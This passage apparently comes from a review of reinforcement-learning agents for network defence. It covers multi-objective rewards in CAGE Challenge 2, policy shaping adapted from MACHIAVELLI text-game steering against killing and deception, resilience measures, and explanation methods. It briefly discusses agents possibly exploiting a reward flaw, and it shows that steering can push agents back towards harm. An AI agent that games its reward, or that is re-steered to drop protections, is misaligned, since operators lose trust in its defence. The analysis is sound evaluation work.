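Policies can then no longer all be ranked from worst to best. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other achievable policy dominates. Suppose four policies score (10, 0), (4, 4), (3, 3) and (0, 10), with security first and service second. The policy at (4, 4) dominates the one at (3, 3), and the remaining three form the front. Switching between any two of these three always gives up some security or some service, so the choice among them depends on how much weight each party's interests get.

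The simplest way to search for the front is to give each objective a weight, train a policy on the weighted total, and repeat with other weights. This can miss good compromises. If the weights in the example add up to 1, the policy at (4, 4) always totals 4, while the better of the two extremes totals at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the compromise. *Chebyshev scaling* avoids this by minimising the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score on each objective. With an ideal of (10, 10) and equal weights of 0.5, the largest shortfall is 3 for the compromise and 5 for each extreme, so the method selects the compromise.

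### The multi-objective defence game

O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues (2024) applied these ideas to a version of CAGE Challenge 2 in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*. They worked at Roke Manor Research, a British defence contractor, with funding from the UK Ministry of Defence's research agency. They objected that whoever writes the standard reward fixes the trade-off in advance, and the people who run the network cannot change it. An agent trained to prioritise a server might keep restoring it and so lock out the people who need it.

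In O'Driscoll and colleagues' main game, the security objective is the original CAGE reward, including the 1-point penalty for a restore. The second objective, called "sign of life", represents the green agents, which simulate users. At each step the program picks machines at random and awards points for the ports, or network entry points, that a green agent can reach on them. The blue agent can start services during an episode, which opens ports, and a restore shuts those services down. In an earlier version of the game, the blue agent always got the best possible score for avoiding disruption, so they made the network harder to defend by increasing the number of user computers from five to nine and enterprise servers from three to six. Episodes last 512 steps, and the attacker is Meander.

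Open ports are a rough measure of whether people can work. In the original CAGE Challenge 2, the only blue actions that start a service are the decoys. O'Driscoll and colleagues don't specify whether the new game kept the same list of actions. If it did, blue may have earned some of its service points by opening fake services that no employee would use.

They compared two algorithms. *Multi-Objective PPO* (MOPPO) modifies PPO by estimating a separate *advantage* for each objective and combining these using weights that the operator supplies. An action's advantage is an estimate of how much better it turned out than expected. For example, if a restore has an advantage of +2 for security and −3 for service, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a total of +1, which makes the restore more likely, while weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give −1, which makes it less likely. The weights stay fixed during training,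 and each set of weights produces its own policy.

A *Pareto-Conditioned Network* (PCN) is meant to cover the whole front with one neural network. During training, the network receives the observation and the total that the episode later reached on each objective, and learns which actions went with which totals. Afterwards, the operator enters the totals they want and a number of steps, and the network should choose actions that reach those totals in that many steps.

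O'Driscoll and colleagues trained eleven MOPPO policies, changing the objective weights in steps of 0.1. Each policy took 750,000 training steps and about 4 hours, for a total of about 44 hours. PCN took 10 million steps and 48 hours. The training times would not stay this close with more objectives, because three objectives at the same spacing would require 66 MOPPO policies and about 264 hours.

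The MOPPO policies fell into three groups:

- With a weight of 0 to 0.2 on service, they behaved much like an agent trained on security alone.
- Between 0.3 and 0.6, green agents gained a lot of access and red gained little.
- Above 0.6, security fell sharply for little further gain in access, and with all the weight on service red disrupted the operational server.

The middle group is the most useful result because it suggests that a defender trained only on the CAGE reward gives up service to users that it could have provided with almost no loss of reward. The weights don't carry over to other networks, because they depend on how many points a port or a compromised server is worth. Chebyshev scaling gave slightly higher scores for some policies but bunched more of them at the extremes.

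PCN did badly. O'Driscoll and colleagues gave it the average scores of each of the eleven MOPPO policies in turn as targets, and it behaved much the same whatever the target, with very large variation between episodes. They attribute this to chance, because the attacker and the green agents both act partly at random and PCN cannot distinguish high scores due to the agent's actions from those due to luck. For example, if green happened to try machines with many open ports, the network learned to associate that episode's actions with good service.

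In another comparison, MOPPO with two equally weighted objectives, intrusion and disruption, learned about 30% faster than ordinary PPO trained on their sum and reached a final score about 17% higher. This result is less convincing than it looks. Equal weights rank policies in the same order as the sum, so any real advantage must come from estimating the two objectives separately, and the published curves show only a typical run.

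Since then, researchers have moved towards agents that can pursue many goals. Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues (2025), in *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks*, defined 43 pairs, each consisting of a goal to reach and a measure of disruption to keep low. One goal is to trick an active attacker into believing it has succeeded against a decoy, and to do nothing when there is no attacker. The measure that goes with it, x, combines the share of steps on which the defender intervened with the share of bad service events. The reward is

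½e^(−x²) + ½ if the agent reaches the goal, and ½e^(−x²) if it does not.

An agent that fails without disturbing anyone earns at most 0.5, and one that succeeds always earns more than 0.5, however much disruption it causes. Security therefore comes first, and disruption to users affects only the ranking between two successes or two failures. Another reward in the same work adds up separate scores for beating the attacker, for service quality and for avoiding needless isolation of machines, so an agent that loses to the attacker but serves users well can outscore one that wins by disrupting users.

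On a network of 200 machines, agents trained on gradually harder and more varied tasks stopped attacks better than agents trained on one fixed task, but the fixed-task agents gave users better service when no attack was under way. An organisation that is rarely attacked might reasonably prefer the fixed-task agents.

### What happens without a price on disruption

The same group that had adjusted the CAGE penalties in 2023 later questioned whether designers should set so many of them. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, compared five rewards:

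- *sparse positive*: 1 point for each step on which the network is clean (in CAGE, red may keep its first foothold);
- *sparse negative*: minus 1 point only when the worst has happened, which means every machine compromised or, in CAGE, the operational server disrupted;
- *sparse positive-negative*: both of these together;
- *dense negative*: minus 1 point for each compromised machine;
- *complex dense negative*: penalties for compromised machines and for the defender's own actions, which in CAGE is the standard reward.

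They trained 25 agents for each reward in each setting, using a corrected, faster copy of CAGE Challenge 2 and a simpler simulator, Yawning Titan, with networks of 2 to 50 machines. They used the dense negative reward only in Yawning Titan.

To compare agents trained on different rewards, Bates and colleagues used a common score: the largest number of machines that red held at any moment in a step. This count includes machines that blue recovered before the step ended, which the ordinary reward leaves out. They measured risk as the average of this score over the worst 5% of cases. They also measured how much performance fluctuated during training and how much it differed between runs.

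In Yawning Titan, with decoys available, agents trained on the sparse positive-negative reward had an average of 2.0 machines compromised, against 6.2 for those trained on the complex dense reward. In the worst 5% of cases, the averages were 2.2 and 6.5. In CAGE the differences were small. Sparse positive agents averaged 1.29 compromised machines, against 1.41 for standard-reward agents, but they did worse in the worst 5% of cases, averaging 3.11 against 2.02. The claim that simple rewards give lower-risk agents therefore holds in Yawning Titan but not in CAGE, the more realistic of the two.

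The counts of what the agents did in CAGE show more clearly who bore the disruption. These are averages per 100-step episode against B-line:

| | Sparse positive reward | Standard CAGE reward |
|---|---|---|
| Restores of user computers | 62.9 | 16.3 |
| Restores of enterprise servers | 3.0 | 57.4 |
| Restores of the operational server | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| All restores | 66.3 | 85.6 |
| Times red had root access to enterprise servers | 1.3 | 21.8 |
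| Disruptions of the operational server by red | 0.28 | 0.03 |

The sparse-reward agents, which faced no penalty for restoring a machine, made fewer restores overall. Bates and colleagues attribute this to the standard reward, which penalises wiping a workstation as much as leaving it compromised for ten steps. Agents trained on that reward therefore put off acting until the attacker reached the servers. Bates and colleagues regard the sparse-reward agents as better aligned with a defender's goals, but these agents interrupted people at workstations nearly four times as often.

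I̶t̶ is doubtful, though, that the price itself caused so many restores.

The standard-reward agents lost about 99 points per episode on the reward they were trained to maximise, mostly from the penalty for restores. The contest winner that Bates and colleagues retrained in 2023 lost about 16 against the same attacker. Each restore loses a point and agents cannot gain points, so that agent cannot have averaged more than about 16 restores per episode. The two versions of the simulator differ slightly, but hardly enough to explain the gap. A well-trained agent can evidently keep restores rare under the standard penalty, and the 2026 comparison, which used default training settings, mostly measures how easily PPO learns from each reward.

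The agents trained with sparse rewards did not consistently avoid disruption either. In Yawning Titan, when red moved first in each step, they restored a machine on all 100 steps, while agents penalised for restores did so on 81. When blue moved first, the sparse agents relied almost entirely on decoys. Their reward did not penalise disruption, so the only deterrent to a restore was that it used up a step. Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards as the default, but an organisation that cares about interruptions would lose the only reward term that accounts for them.

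### Harms that a large gain can buy

With any finite penalty, the agent may still harm users when the gain is large enough. In a 100-step episode of CAGE Challenge 2, the penalty would have to be roughly 1,500 points to rule this out. However, the 2023 results against Meander suggest that penalties of very unequal size can spoil training.

Trades of this kind can also arise without anyone choosing them. Bates and colleagues suggest that, under the standard CAGE reward, the best way to protect the operational server may be to sacrifice the enterprise servers and keep the attacker busy there, which they call untenable for a real network. This trade results from setting one penalty at 10 and another at 1.

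The usual objection to an absolute ban is that it can leave the network undefended, and Silva's design has this weakness. After fifty restores, his program blocks any more until the episode ends, however strong the evidence of an attack, and the agent does nothing if no permitted action remains. An attacker that provoked fifty restores early on would face a much weaker defender afterwards. Silva accepts that a deployed system would need a way to escalate once a budget runs out.

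Ranking the objectives removes the need to weight them against each other, because no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one. O'Driscoll and colleagues briefly tried a *lexicographic* algorithm, which ranks objectives this way, but it ran slowly and had not matched MOPPO's scores when they submitted their paper. Ranking also works badly when harm varies in degree. If uninterrupted service came first, the agent would reject any restore that closed even one port. If security came first, as in the goal-based reward of Molina-Markham and colleagues, it would accept any amount of disruption to stop an attack.

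For ordinary interruptions the reply seems right. When a ban spares an employee from a restore, the attacker often keeps that employee's machine, so a penalty or a limit can weigh one harm to that person against another. The reply is much weaker when the ban protects outsiders. Callers to an emergency line gain nothing from the factory's security, and a hard constraint that keeps their server running leaves the factory's owner to bear the extra risk.

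## Changing a trained agent's priorities without retraining it

Penalties, limits and weights take effect during training, so an operator who wants to change them usually has to train a new agent. That can take hours, and priorities may change during an attack, for instance when a factory learns that the intruder is after its payroll records. Policy shaping avoids this delay by adjusting the agent after training.

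The main test of this idea in network defence is a 2026 study by Mujtaba and colleagues at Kitware, a software company in New York State. Two US military research bodies funded the study. Three of the researchers had earlier used the method in text adventure games, where the rules concerned plain wrongdoing such as killing and lying.

### Steering agents in text games

MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark of 134 text-based games in which the player picks an action from a list in each scene. Annotators marked which actions involve killing, deception, stealing, spying and other wrongs. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate RL agent to collect points in each of ten games. They then steered the trained agents away from one kind of wrongdoing at a time, without retraining them.

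The steering relies on classifiers, which are language models trained on other games to predict whether an action counts as, say, killing. The program reverses the sign of the classifier's score for each action, then turns the scores into probabilities with a *softmax* function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. The action least likely to involve killing therefore gets the highest probability. The program then takes a weighted average of these probabilities and the trained agent's own, where α, a number between 0 and 1, is the classifier's weight.

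In the table, random play scores 100 for each kind of wrongdoing. For the steered agents, the killing column comes from agents steered against killing, and the deception column from agents steered against deception. Their total is an average over agents that were each steered against one kind of wrongdoing.

| Agent | Share of available points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
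| Random play | 12.0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7% | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9% | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Trained with a penalty for harm | 27.7% | 106 | 102 | 98 |

Steering clearly reduces the type of violation it targets. Overall, though, the agent at α = 0.5 committed as many violations as a random agent and lost nearly half its points. The last row shows an older method from the benchmark's creators, which lowers the estimated value of harmful actions during training. It kept 93% of the points with only slightly more violations in total, so an operator who knew the rules in advance would probably do better to include them in training.

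Steering against one wrong can also encourage another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in a scene. The classifiers were also prone to false alarms. The published scores for the killing classifier imply that only about one in nine of the actions it flagged was a killing. In a game, a false alarm mostly makes the agent more cautious, but a network defender that reacts to one may neglect a real attack elsewhere.

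### Mixing two policies by hand

The network version uses the same average:

π(a | o) = (1 − α) π_RL(a | o) + α π_align(a | o)

Here π_RL is the trained policy, π_align is an alignment policy that favours whatever the operator wants protected, and o is the agent's current observation. The operator chooses confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each action a then gets a score z(a) for how much it would contribute to that property in a single step, and the target τ is the highest score that any action could reach. The distance d(a) measures how far an action falls short of the target, and a softmax turns the distances into probabilities:

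π_align(a | o) = e^(−d(a)) / Σ e^(−d(a′))

The sum is over all available actions. When there are several properties, d is the straight-line distance between the list of scores and the list of targets.

Suppose that the attacker has hit the authentication server and that the operator has asked for confidentiality. The agent has three actions. Restoring the authentication server reaches the target, so its distance is 0, while restoring the operational server and monitoring both have a distance of 3. The softmax terms are 1, 0.05 and 0.05, which gives probabilities of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The trained policy cares mostly about the operational server:

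| Action | Trained policy | Alignment policy | Mixed, α = 0.2 | Mixed, α = 0.5 | Mixed, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore authentication server | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Restore operational server | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Monitor | 0.08 | 0.045 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Mixing the policies is equivalent to picking one at random at each step, the alignment policy with probability α and the original policy otherwise. Each action comes from a single policy, with no joint planning. An action that the alignment policy never takes therefore keeps 1 − α of its original probability. At α = 0.5, an agent that would have taken a forbidden action 90% of the time still takes it at least 45% of the time.

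The scale of the scores also matters. The real agent has 178 actions on the smallest network. If one action had a distance of 0 and the other 177 had a distance of 3, the best action would get only about 10% of the probability. In the experiment, the alignment policy chose a suitable action almost every time, so either the distances were much larger or the program sharpened the probabilities in a way the formula omits.

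Mujtaba and colleagues also propose an adaptive version, in which α is 1 when the agent's observation shows that the attacker is currently disrupting a protected server, and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore switches between two complete policies and never mixes them within a step.

### How the experiment measures damage

The servers to protect come from Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*. They imagined a payroll system in which staff log in through an authentication server, enter their hours through a web server and fetch payslips from a database. Their measure, the *resilience drop*, adds up the steps on which an attacker disrupts each server:

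ΔR = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ cost(i, j) × Σₜ Nⱼ(t)

Nⱼ(t) is 1 if the attacker disrupts server j at step t and 0 otherwise. The cost measures how much disrupting that server damages property i (confidentiality, integrity or availability). The weights wᵢ add up to 1. Dividing the sum by its largest possible value gives a number between 0 (no disruption) and 1.

The Kitware experiment gives confidentiality a weight of 0.6 and integrity and availability 0.2 each, with equal costs. The authentication server counts towards all three properties, the database towards confidentiality and availability, and the web server towards integrity and availability. One step of disruption therefore adds 1.0 for the authentication server, 0.8 for the database and 0.4 for the web server. If the attacker disrupted the database on four steps out of ten and the web server on another three, the drop would be (4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.4)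 / 10 = 0.44.

Mujtaba and colleagues credit these weights to a paper by Cadet and colleagues. The March 2025 version of that paper uses either equal weights or a weight of 0.8 on availability. The choice affects the results. With equal weights, the database and the web server would each count for two thirds of a point.

### The results on the small network

The experiment uses a modified CAGE Challenge 2 with 16 machines, three of them protected, and larger versions with 31, 46 and 61 machines. For each method, Mujtaba and colleagues trained five agents with different random seeds and ran 100 test episodes. The main attacker moves through the network at random in search of protected servers. Another targets only the operational server, and three versions of B-line head straight for the servers tied to one property.

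The rival method is reward shaping, with a bonus of λ points for each action that helps the chosen property. These are the results for confidentiality on the 16-machine network, against the main attacker:

| Agent | Alignment score | Reward | Resilience drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 0.00 | −3199.12 | 0.61 |
| Unaligned | 0.00 | −587.69 | 0.61 |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | 0.53 | −991.39 | 0.29 |
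| Alignment policy only, α = 1 | 1.00 | −3648.42 | 0.27 |
| Reward shaping, λ = 3 | 0.90 | −723.16 | 0.27 |
| Adaptive | 0.52 | −969.98 | 0.28 |

All four aligned agents cut the damage to the protected servers by more than half. Policy shaping does this with a single trained agent, which an operator could switch to prioritising integrity a minute later. That is an advantage, but several of the other numbers are less impressive than they look.

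The unaligned agent did no better than monitoring because its reward did not include these servers. Mujtaba and colleagues removed them so that they could study reward and alignment as separate goals. The standard CAGE reward would have given the servers some protection. The fall from 0.61 to 0.28 is therefore the effect of shaping on an agent trained with no incentive to defend them. Shaping would probably improve an agent less if it already defended them, but not well enough.

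The alignment score is the share of steps on which the agent takes an action that suits the chosen property. Because the alignment policy is designed to pick those actions, a score of 1.00 at α = 1 and about 0.5 at α = 0.5 is almost guaranteed. The design also makes it almost certain that the scores will stay the same as the network grows, which Mujtaba and colleagues present as evidence that the method generalises.

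The resilience drop is better evidence than the alignment score because it measures what the attacker achieved. On the 61-machine network, an agent aligned to integrity at α = 1 had a perfect alignment score, but its resilience drop was 0.61, the same as the unaligned agent's. Integrity covers the authentication and web servers, so the attacker probably turned to the undefended databases. The same thing seems to happen on the small network, where the confidentiality agent leaves only the web server undefended. If the normalisation follows Cadet and colleagues, that agent's drop of 0.27 means the web server was disrupted on about two thirds of all steps. With equal weights, the same attack would give a drop of about 0.45.

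### What full alignment gives up

At α = 1, the agent lost 449 more points of reward than one that only watched the network. Restores explain less than half of this gap, because restoring a machine on every step would lose only 200 points. The attacker's behaviour may explain the rest. Cadet and colleagues observed that an attacker that meets no resistance settles on one server and keeps disrupting it. When that server is a protected one, the disruption does not reduce the reward. Driving the attacker off may send it back into the parts of the network that do affect the reward, which are undefended at α = 1. Against the other attackers, the same agent earned more reward than monitoring alone.

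Most of the loss comes from raising α above 0.5. Raising α from 0 to 0.5 loses about 404 points and lowers the resilience drop by 0.32. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 loses another 2,657 points and lowers the drop by only 0.02. This may be because, at α = 0.5, the coin toss gives the trained policy a turn every second step on average, so a machine outside the protected group waits only briefly for help. At α = 0.9 the average wait is ten steps, and at α = 1 the machine gets no help.

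The reward figures need some caution because one of the losses is larger than the published formula allows. On the 61-machine network, an agent aligned to availability at α = 1 lost 47,764 points in 500 steps, or about 96 per step. The formula gives a maximum loss of 78 per step, and only if the attacker held all 61 machines, every machine counted as a server, and the agent restored a machine on the same step as a disruption. The simulator must have deducted points for something else, perhaps for each disrupted machine separately. Comparisons between methods on the same network should still hold, but readers cannot work out the number of restores or disruptions from these totals.

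Reward shaping did better on the small network. With λ = 3, it matched the lowest resilience drop in the table and lost about 250 fewer points than the adaptive agent. With λ = 1.5, it equalled or beat the adaptive agent on every measure, scoring 0.53 on alignment, −657.89 on reward and 0.28 on resilience drop. Results in the games were similar. These experiments give little reason to choose policy shaping when the priorities are known before deployment and the network is small.

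### Larger networks

The case for policy shaping rests mainly on the larger networks, where reward shaping broke down. The breakdown was sharpest for availability, which covers all the protected servers:

| Machines | Reward shaping (λ = 3): alignment | Reward shaping: resilience drop | Reward shaping: reward | Adaptive: resilience drop | Adaptive: reward | Monitoring only: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
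| 16 | 0.89 | 0.01 | −1,146 | 0.08 | −1,842 | −3,199 |
| 31 | 0.87 | 0.02 | −2,513 | 0.08 | −5,353 | −5,483 |
| 46 | 0.06 | 0.48 | −2,974 | 0.08 | −11,206 | −8,343 |
| 61 | 0.00 | 0.61 | −2,938 | 0.08 | −17,074 | −9,248 |

With 31 machines, reward shaping still protected the servers better than the adaptive agent did and lost less than half as much reward. With 46, reward shaping barely protected them. The adaptive agent protected the servers at every network size, but on the two largest networks it earned less reward than an agent that only monitored. An operator of such a network would have to choose between an agent that neglects the protected servers and one that gives up nearly everything else. Mujtaba and colleagues call the adaptive approach "a balanced and practical solution", a description that fits the confidentiality results much better than these results.

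They suggest that reward shaping failed because the bonus becomes rare or diluted as the agent has more situations and actions to learn about. That may be part of the reason, but it does not explain well why the agent trained for availability failed first. Availability covers the most servers, so more actions should earn the bonus, yet at 46 machines the agents trained for confidentiality and integrity still scored 0.55 and 0.74. All the agents also used the unaligned agent's learning settings. Training time grew with the network, but nobody appears to have tuned the settings for the larger sizes. A better-tuned agent might still work on larger networks.

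A low alignment score did not always mean poor protection either. At 61 machines, the agent trained with reward shaping for confidentiality scored 0.06 on alignment, yet its resilience drop was 0.35, close to the 0.31 of the agent at α = 1. It also lost 4,028 points, compared with 16,992 for that agent. Perhaps it had learned to stop the attacker before the attacker reached the protected servers, and the alignment score would give no credit for this because it counts actions on the servers themselves.

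The claim that the agent needs no retraining covers only changes of priorities, not changes to the network. Mujtaba and colleagues trained new base agents for each of the four network sizes, so the experiment does not test whether a policy trained on 16 machines could defend 61. Real networks change all the time. Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025), in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, list attackers, defenders, failures and ordinary growth among the causes, and warn that agents trained on a fixed network tend to overfit to it. An operator who adds a subnet may therefore need to retrain the agent anyway, and could revise the reward at the same time.

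### Reacting after the harm

The adaptive rule's one clear strength is that it interferes very little when the protected servers are not under attack. Against the attacker that targets only the operational server, the confidentiality version lost 731 points, compared with 729 for the unaligned agent, 804 with α fixed at 0.5 and 2,964 with α fixed at 1.

Its weakness is that when the attacker disrupts a protected server, the agent detects this and changes policy only at the next step. Against the main attacker, the adaptive agent scored about 0.52 on alignment. Since the unaligned policy scores 0 and the alignment policy scores 1, the emergency setting must have been on for roughly half of all steps. The score was nearly the same for every property, network size and attacker for which there is a figure, so the agent seems to have spent about half of each of these episodes responding to damage.

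The delay in switching explains little of the remaining damage, at least as measured by the resilience drop. Against the B-line attacker that targets confidentiality on the small network, the adaptive agent had a drop of 0.17. The agent at α = 1, which never has to switch, had a drop of 0.16, while reward shaping with λ = 3 had a drop of 0.01. The bigger problem is probably that the alignment policy scores each action by its effect in a single step. Training with a bonus lets an agent learn that a decoy placed now may prevent a break-in ten steps later, which the softmax formula cannot represent.

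Mujtaba and colleagues propose raising α at the first signs of a break-in instead of waiting for a disruption. Cadet and colleagues had already built a similar response into training. When one of their agents finds evidence of compromise on a machine, a mask limits its next choice to recovery actions on compromised machines, and the agent learns its policy under that rule. Their ordinary PPO agent allowed an average of 99 disruptions per episode, and the masked agent allowed 29. A third agent, which also had to put decoys on machines when it saw no evidence of compromise, allowed 2.

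An earlier trigger would bring more false alarms. The Kitware study does not report how the adaptive rule behaves when the observation is wrong. Because the rule has no middle setting, a single mistaken alert gives the alignment policy full control. An attacker that understood the rule could keep the defender busy by occasionally disrupting an unimportant protected server, and attack the operational server in the meantime.

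### How far these priorities stand in for ethical ones

Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that confidentiality, integrity and availability can serve as proxies for broader human objectives, naming financial cost, mission impact and service disruption. These are mostly concerns of the organisation that runs the network. The study uses "alignment" to mean agreement with whatever the operator asks for, and the rules it encodes are operational.

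The payroll example is the best argument for a connection with ethics. An intruder in that database can read employees' personal records, and if the database goes down, staff may be unable to submit their hours. The costs in the formula are also adjustable, and Cadet and colleagues recommend higher costs for emergency response systems, where an interruption can matter more than any other loss. An operator who knew how many people depended on each server could set the costs accordingly, so that the agent protected those people at least indirectly.

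The measure still handles privacy badly because it counts how long a disruption lasts, while a leak does its harm at once. Copying the payroll database in one step adds 0.8 / 200 = 0.004 to the resilience drop of a 200-step episode, while keeping the same database out of action for 100 steps adds 0.4. The employees would probably consider the leak worse, since restoring the server ends an outage but does not undo the theft of their bank details. The confidentiality agent brought its losses close to zero within about 20 steps on the small network, which is too late for someone whose records the attacker took on the fifth step.

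The resilience drop also counts only the attacker's disruptions, not any harm the defender causes, so an agent that repeatedly restored the authentication server could score very well while nobody could log in. The reward deducts a point for each restore, but the alignment score may count the same restore as a success, and the study does not report how often each agent restored a machine.

The games came closer to ethics than the network study because their classifiers assessed what the agent did to others, whereas the network study's scores measure how well the agent protects certain machines from attackers. A network agent could use the games' approach, with a predictor that estimates how many people each action would interrupt, or how much private data the agent would read while examining a machine, which resembles the spying category in the games. The alignment policy would then favour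 actions with low estimates, and the mixing formula could stay the same. The agent would not need retraining, but somebody would have to build a predictor much more precise than the one that flagged nine actions for each real killing.

Even with a good predictor, the mixture could enforce an absolute ban only at α = 1, which would mean giving up the trained defence. At any lower α, a forbidden action remains possible.

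Easy adjustment is a risk when a rule protects outsiders. In the game experiments, Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents trained under a penalty for harm back towards harm. At α = 0.8, killing rose from 102 to 163 and deception from 98 to 162, about as bad as, or worse than, the agents trained for points alone. They regard this as useful because an operator may need to undo a mistaken rule. But the same control would let an operator under pressure, or an intruder who reached the settings, remove a protection without the consent of the people it covers.

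## Explaining what the agent does

Different people need different explanations of an agent's actions. An analyst on duty may have a minute to decide on one restore, and wants to know the evidence against that machine and why a less disruptive action would not be enough. An auditor reviews the agent's actions weeks later and looks for patterns, such as how often it wiped machines unnecessarily. A developer wants to know whether the agent has learned a bad strategy, and can use graphs of its internal values that would slow an analyst down.

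Revell (2023) drew a similar distinction in *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?*, a poster on a British defence research programme. Explanations that follow an agent step by step need a different design from those for a post-mortem.

Most explanation methods come from classification, where a model gives one label to one input. If a model labels a file as malicious, the reasons for the label must lie in that file. An agent's action also depends on what tended to follow similar actions in training. It may put a decoy on a server because this usually prevented a break-in ten steps later, but that break-in doesn't appear in the current observation. If the policy has a memory, the action also depends on earlier observations. The agent also has more options to choose from (145 actions in CAGE Challenge 2), so an analyst who asks why it chose "restore" usually wants to know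 why it chose that over "remove".

### Attributing one restore

The best-known method of feature attribution is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the payoff is the probability of the chosen action, and the players are the agent's inputs.

Suppose that a defender restores an enterprise server, an action to which its policy gave a probability of 0.95. Three inputs matter: a sign that red has access to the server, a sign that red has scanned it, and a record that the agent's previous action failed. The program hides inputs by replacing them with ordinary background values, and notes the probability of a restore each time. These numbers are invented:

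| Inputs the agent receives | Probability of restore |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| Access | 0.50 |
| Scan | 0.10 |
| Failure | 0.05 |
| Access and scan | 0.65 |
| Access and failure | 0.80 |
| Scan and failure | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.95 |

SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each raises the probability when it arrives. Access adds 0.45 if it comes first, 0.55 if it follows only the scan, 0.75 if it follows only the failure, and 0.85 if it comes last. It comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, so its score is

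(2 × 0.45 + 0.55 + 0.75 + 2 × 0.85) / 6 = 0.65

The failure scores 0.15 and the scan 0.10. The three scores add up to 0.90, exactly the gap between 0.05 and 0.95.

An analyst learns from this that the sign of access mattered most. The scores show why a restore was likely, but not why it was more likely than Remove. To explain that, the program would have to repeat the calculation on the difference between the two probabilities.

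The background values can mislead too. In CAGE Challenge 2, red has to scan a machine before breaking into it. If the program hides the scan but not the access, the agent receives an observation that may never have occurred in training, and its response may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

### Which inputs the CAGE defenders use

Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, applied SHAP to trained CAGE Challenge 2 defenders, using these same three kinds of input. Their system had one specialist policy for each attacker, B-line and Meander, and a controller that chose between them. They worked in four steps:

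1. They recorded each attacker's actions, the outcomes and the resulting changes of state, and drew them as a graph.
2. They used the graph to design a better controller.
3. After training, they took away one kind of input at a time and measured the fall in reward.
4. They calculated SHAP values for the same inputs and compared the rankings.

The graph showed that Meander scans two different machines within its first four steps and B-line does not. A controller using this rule identified the attacker correctly in all 1,000 test episodes. An earlier controller, trained with PPO and using the same four steps, recognised B-line 76.8% of the time and never recognised Meander. This simple explanation clearly helped the developers, but the rule works only because both attackers follow scripts. A red agent that scanned a second machine early on would make the controller choose the wrong specialist.

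The specialist trained against Meander lost about 18 points per 100-step episode with all its inputs, 45 without the scan information, and 781 without the access information. The last figure is nearly 8 points per step, so the red agent was probably disrupting the operational server most of the time. SHAP also ranked access information first and scan information second for all the agents. The two tests disagreed for one of the specialists against B-line, where removing the scan information reduced the score most.

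Foley and colleagues wanted to know whether the agents were really defending the network or exploiting a flaw in the reward. They took the importance of the access input as a sign that the agents had learned that they must remove attackers. But the reward deducts points for each machine on which red has root access, so an agent exploiting a flaw in it would probably rely on the same input. The ranking therefore can't show which of the two the agents were doing.

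### Counting what the agents did

An auditor may not need the agent's reasons. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied two CAGE Challenge 2 entries purely through their behaviour. The entries were Cardiffuni, which came first in the contest, and Mindrake, from Foley's team, which came third.

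They ran the official evaluation, which covers three attackers and three episode lengths, with 1,000 episodes for each combination. Before every blue action, they saved the simulator's record of which machines red held and its level of access to each. They matched each action to the state of its target before and after the action. When red and blue acted on different machines in the same step, the effect of each action was clear. They also logged when each break-in began and ended, and how many decoys a machine had when red attacked it.

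One of the explanations Claypoole and colleagues give is a chart of a single episode, with a row of coloured cells for blue's actions above a row for red's. In the second half, red repeatedly breaks into an enterprise server with ordinary user access, and blue immediately restores it each time. They call this response overkill, because Remove would have been enough.

Overall, roughly 65% to 70% of restores were on machines where red had only user access. Removals were mostly wasted. They made up about 56% of Cardiffuni's actions, but only about one in 215 was on a machine where red had user access, or 0.26% of all its actions. Decoys did much better, blocking up to 94% of the exploits that would have given red full control directly.

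Two agents near the top of the contest restored machines about three times as often as they had to, and neither the score nor a SHAP chart would have shown this. For a rule about disruption, this is the most useful evidence in any of the explanation studies.

It is harder to judge the agents' decisions from the audit, because Claypoole and colleagues compared each action with the true state of the network, which the blue agents can't see. If the agents could not tell user access from root access, a restore may have been a sensible precaution. Auditors of a live network would not have the true state either, and would have to reconstruct it from logs.

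### Watching an agent learn

An auditor sees an agent only after training has fixed its behaviour. In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) track the learning process as it happens, without altering it. They worked mainly at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, and studied attackers, not defenders. They used Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, a simulator that models a network as a graph of machines and normally has no active defender.

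The main attacker uses deep Q-learning. A *Q-value*, Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action, the program compares that estimate with the result:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward just received, γ the discount factor, and s′ the new state. A large δ means that the estimate was badly wrong. The program also stores past experiences and trains on them again. In *prioritised replay*, it picks each experience with a probability proportional to (|δ| + 0.01)^0.6, so it trains more often on those with a large δ.

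The method then has four parts:

1. It averages each action's Q-value over all the states visited, to find out which action the attacker comes to prefer.
2. It splits each attack at the point where the attacker holds half the machines, and compares the two phases.
3. It follows δ and the replay priorities, to find the moments when the estimates change most.
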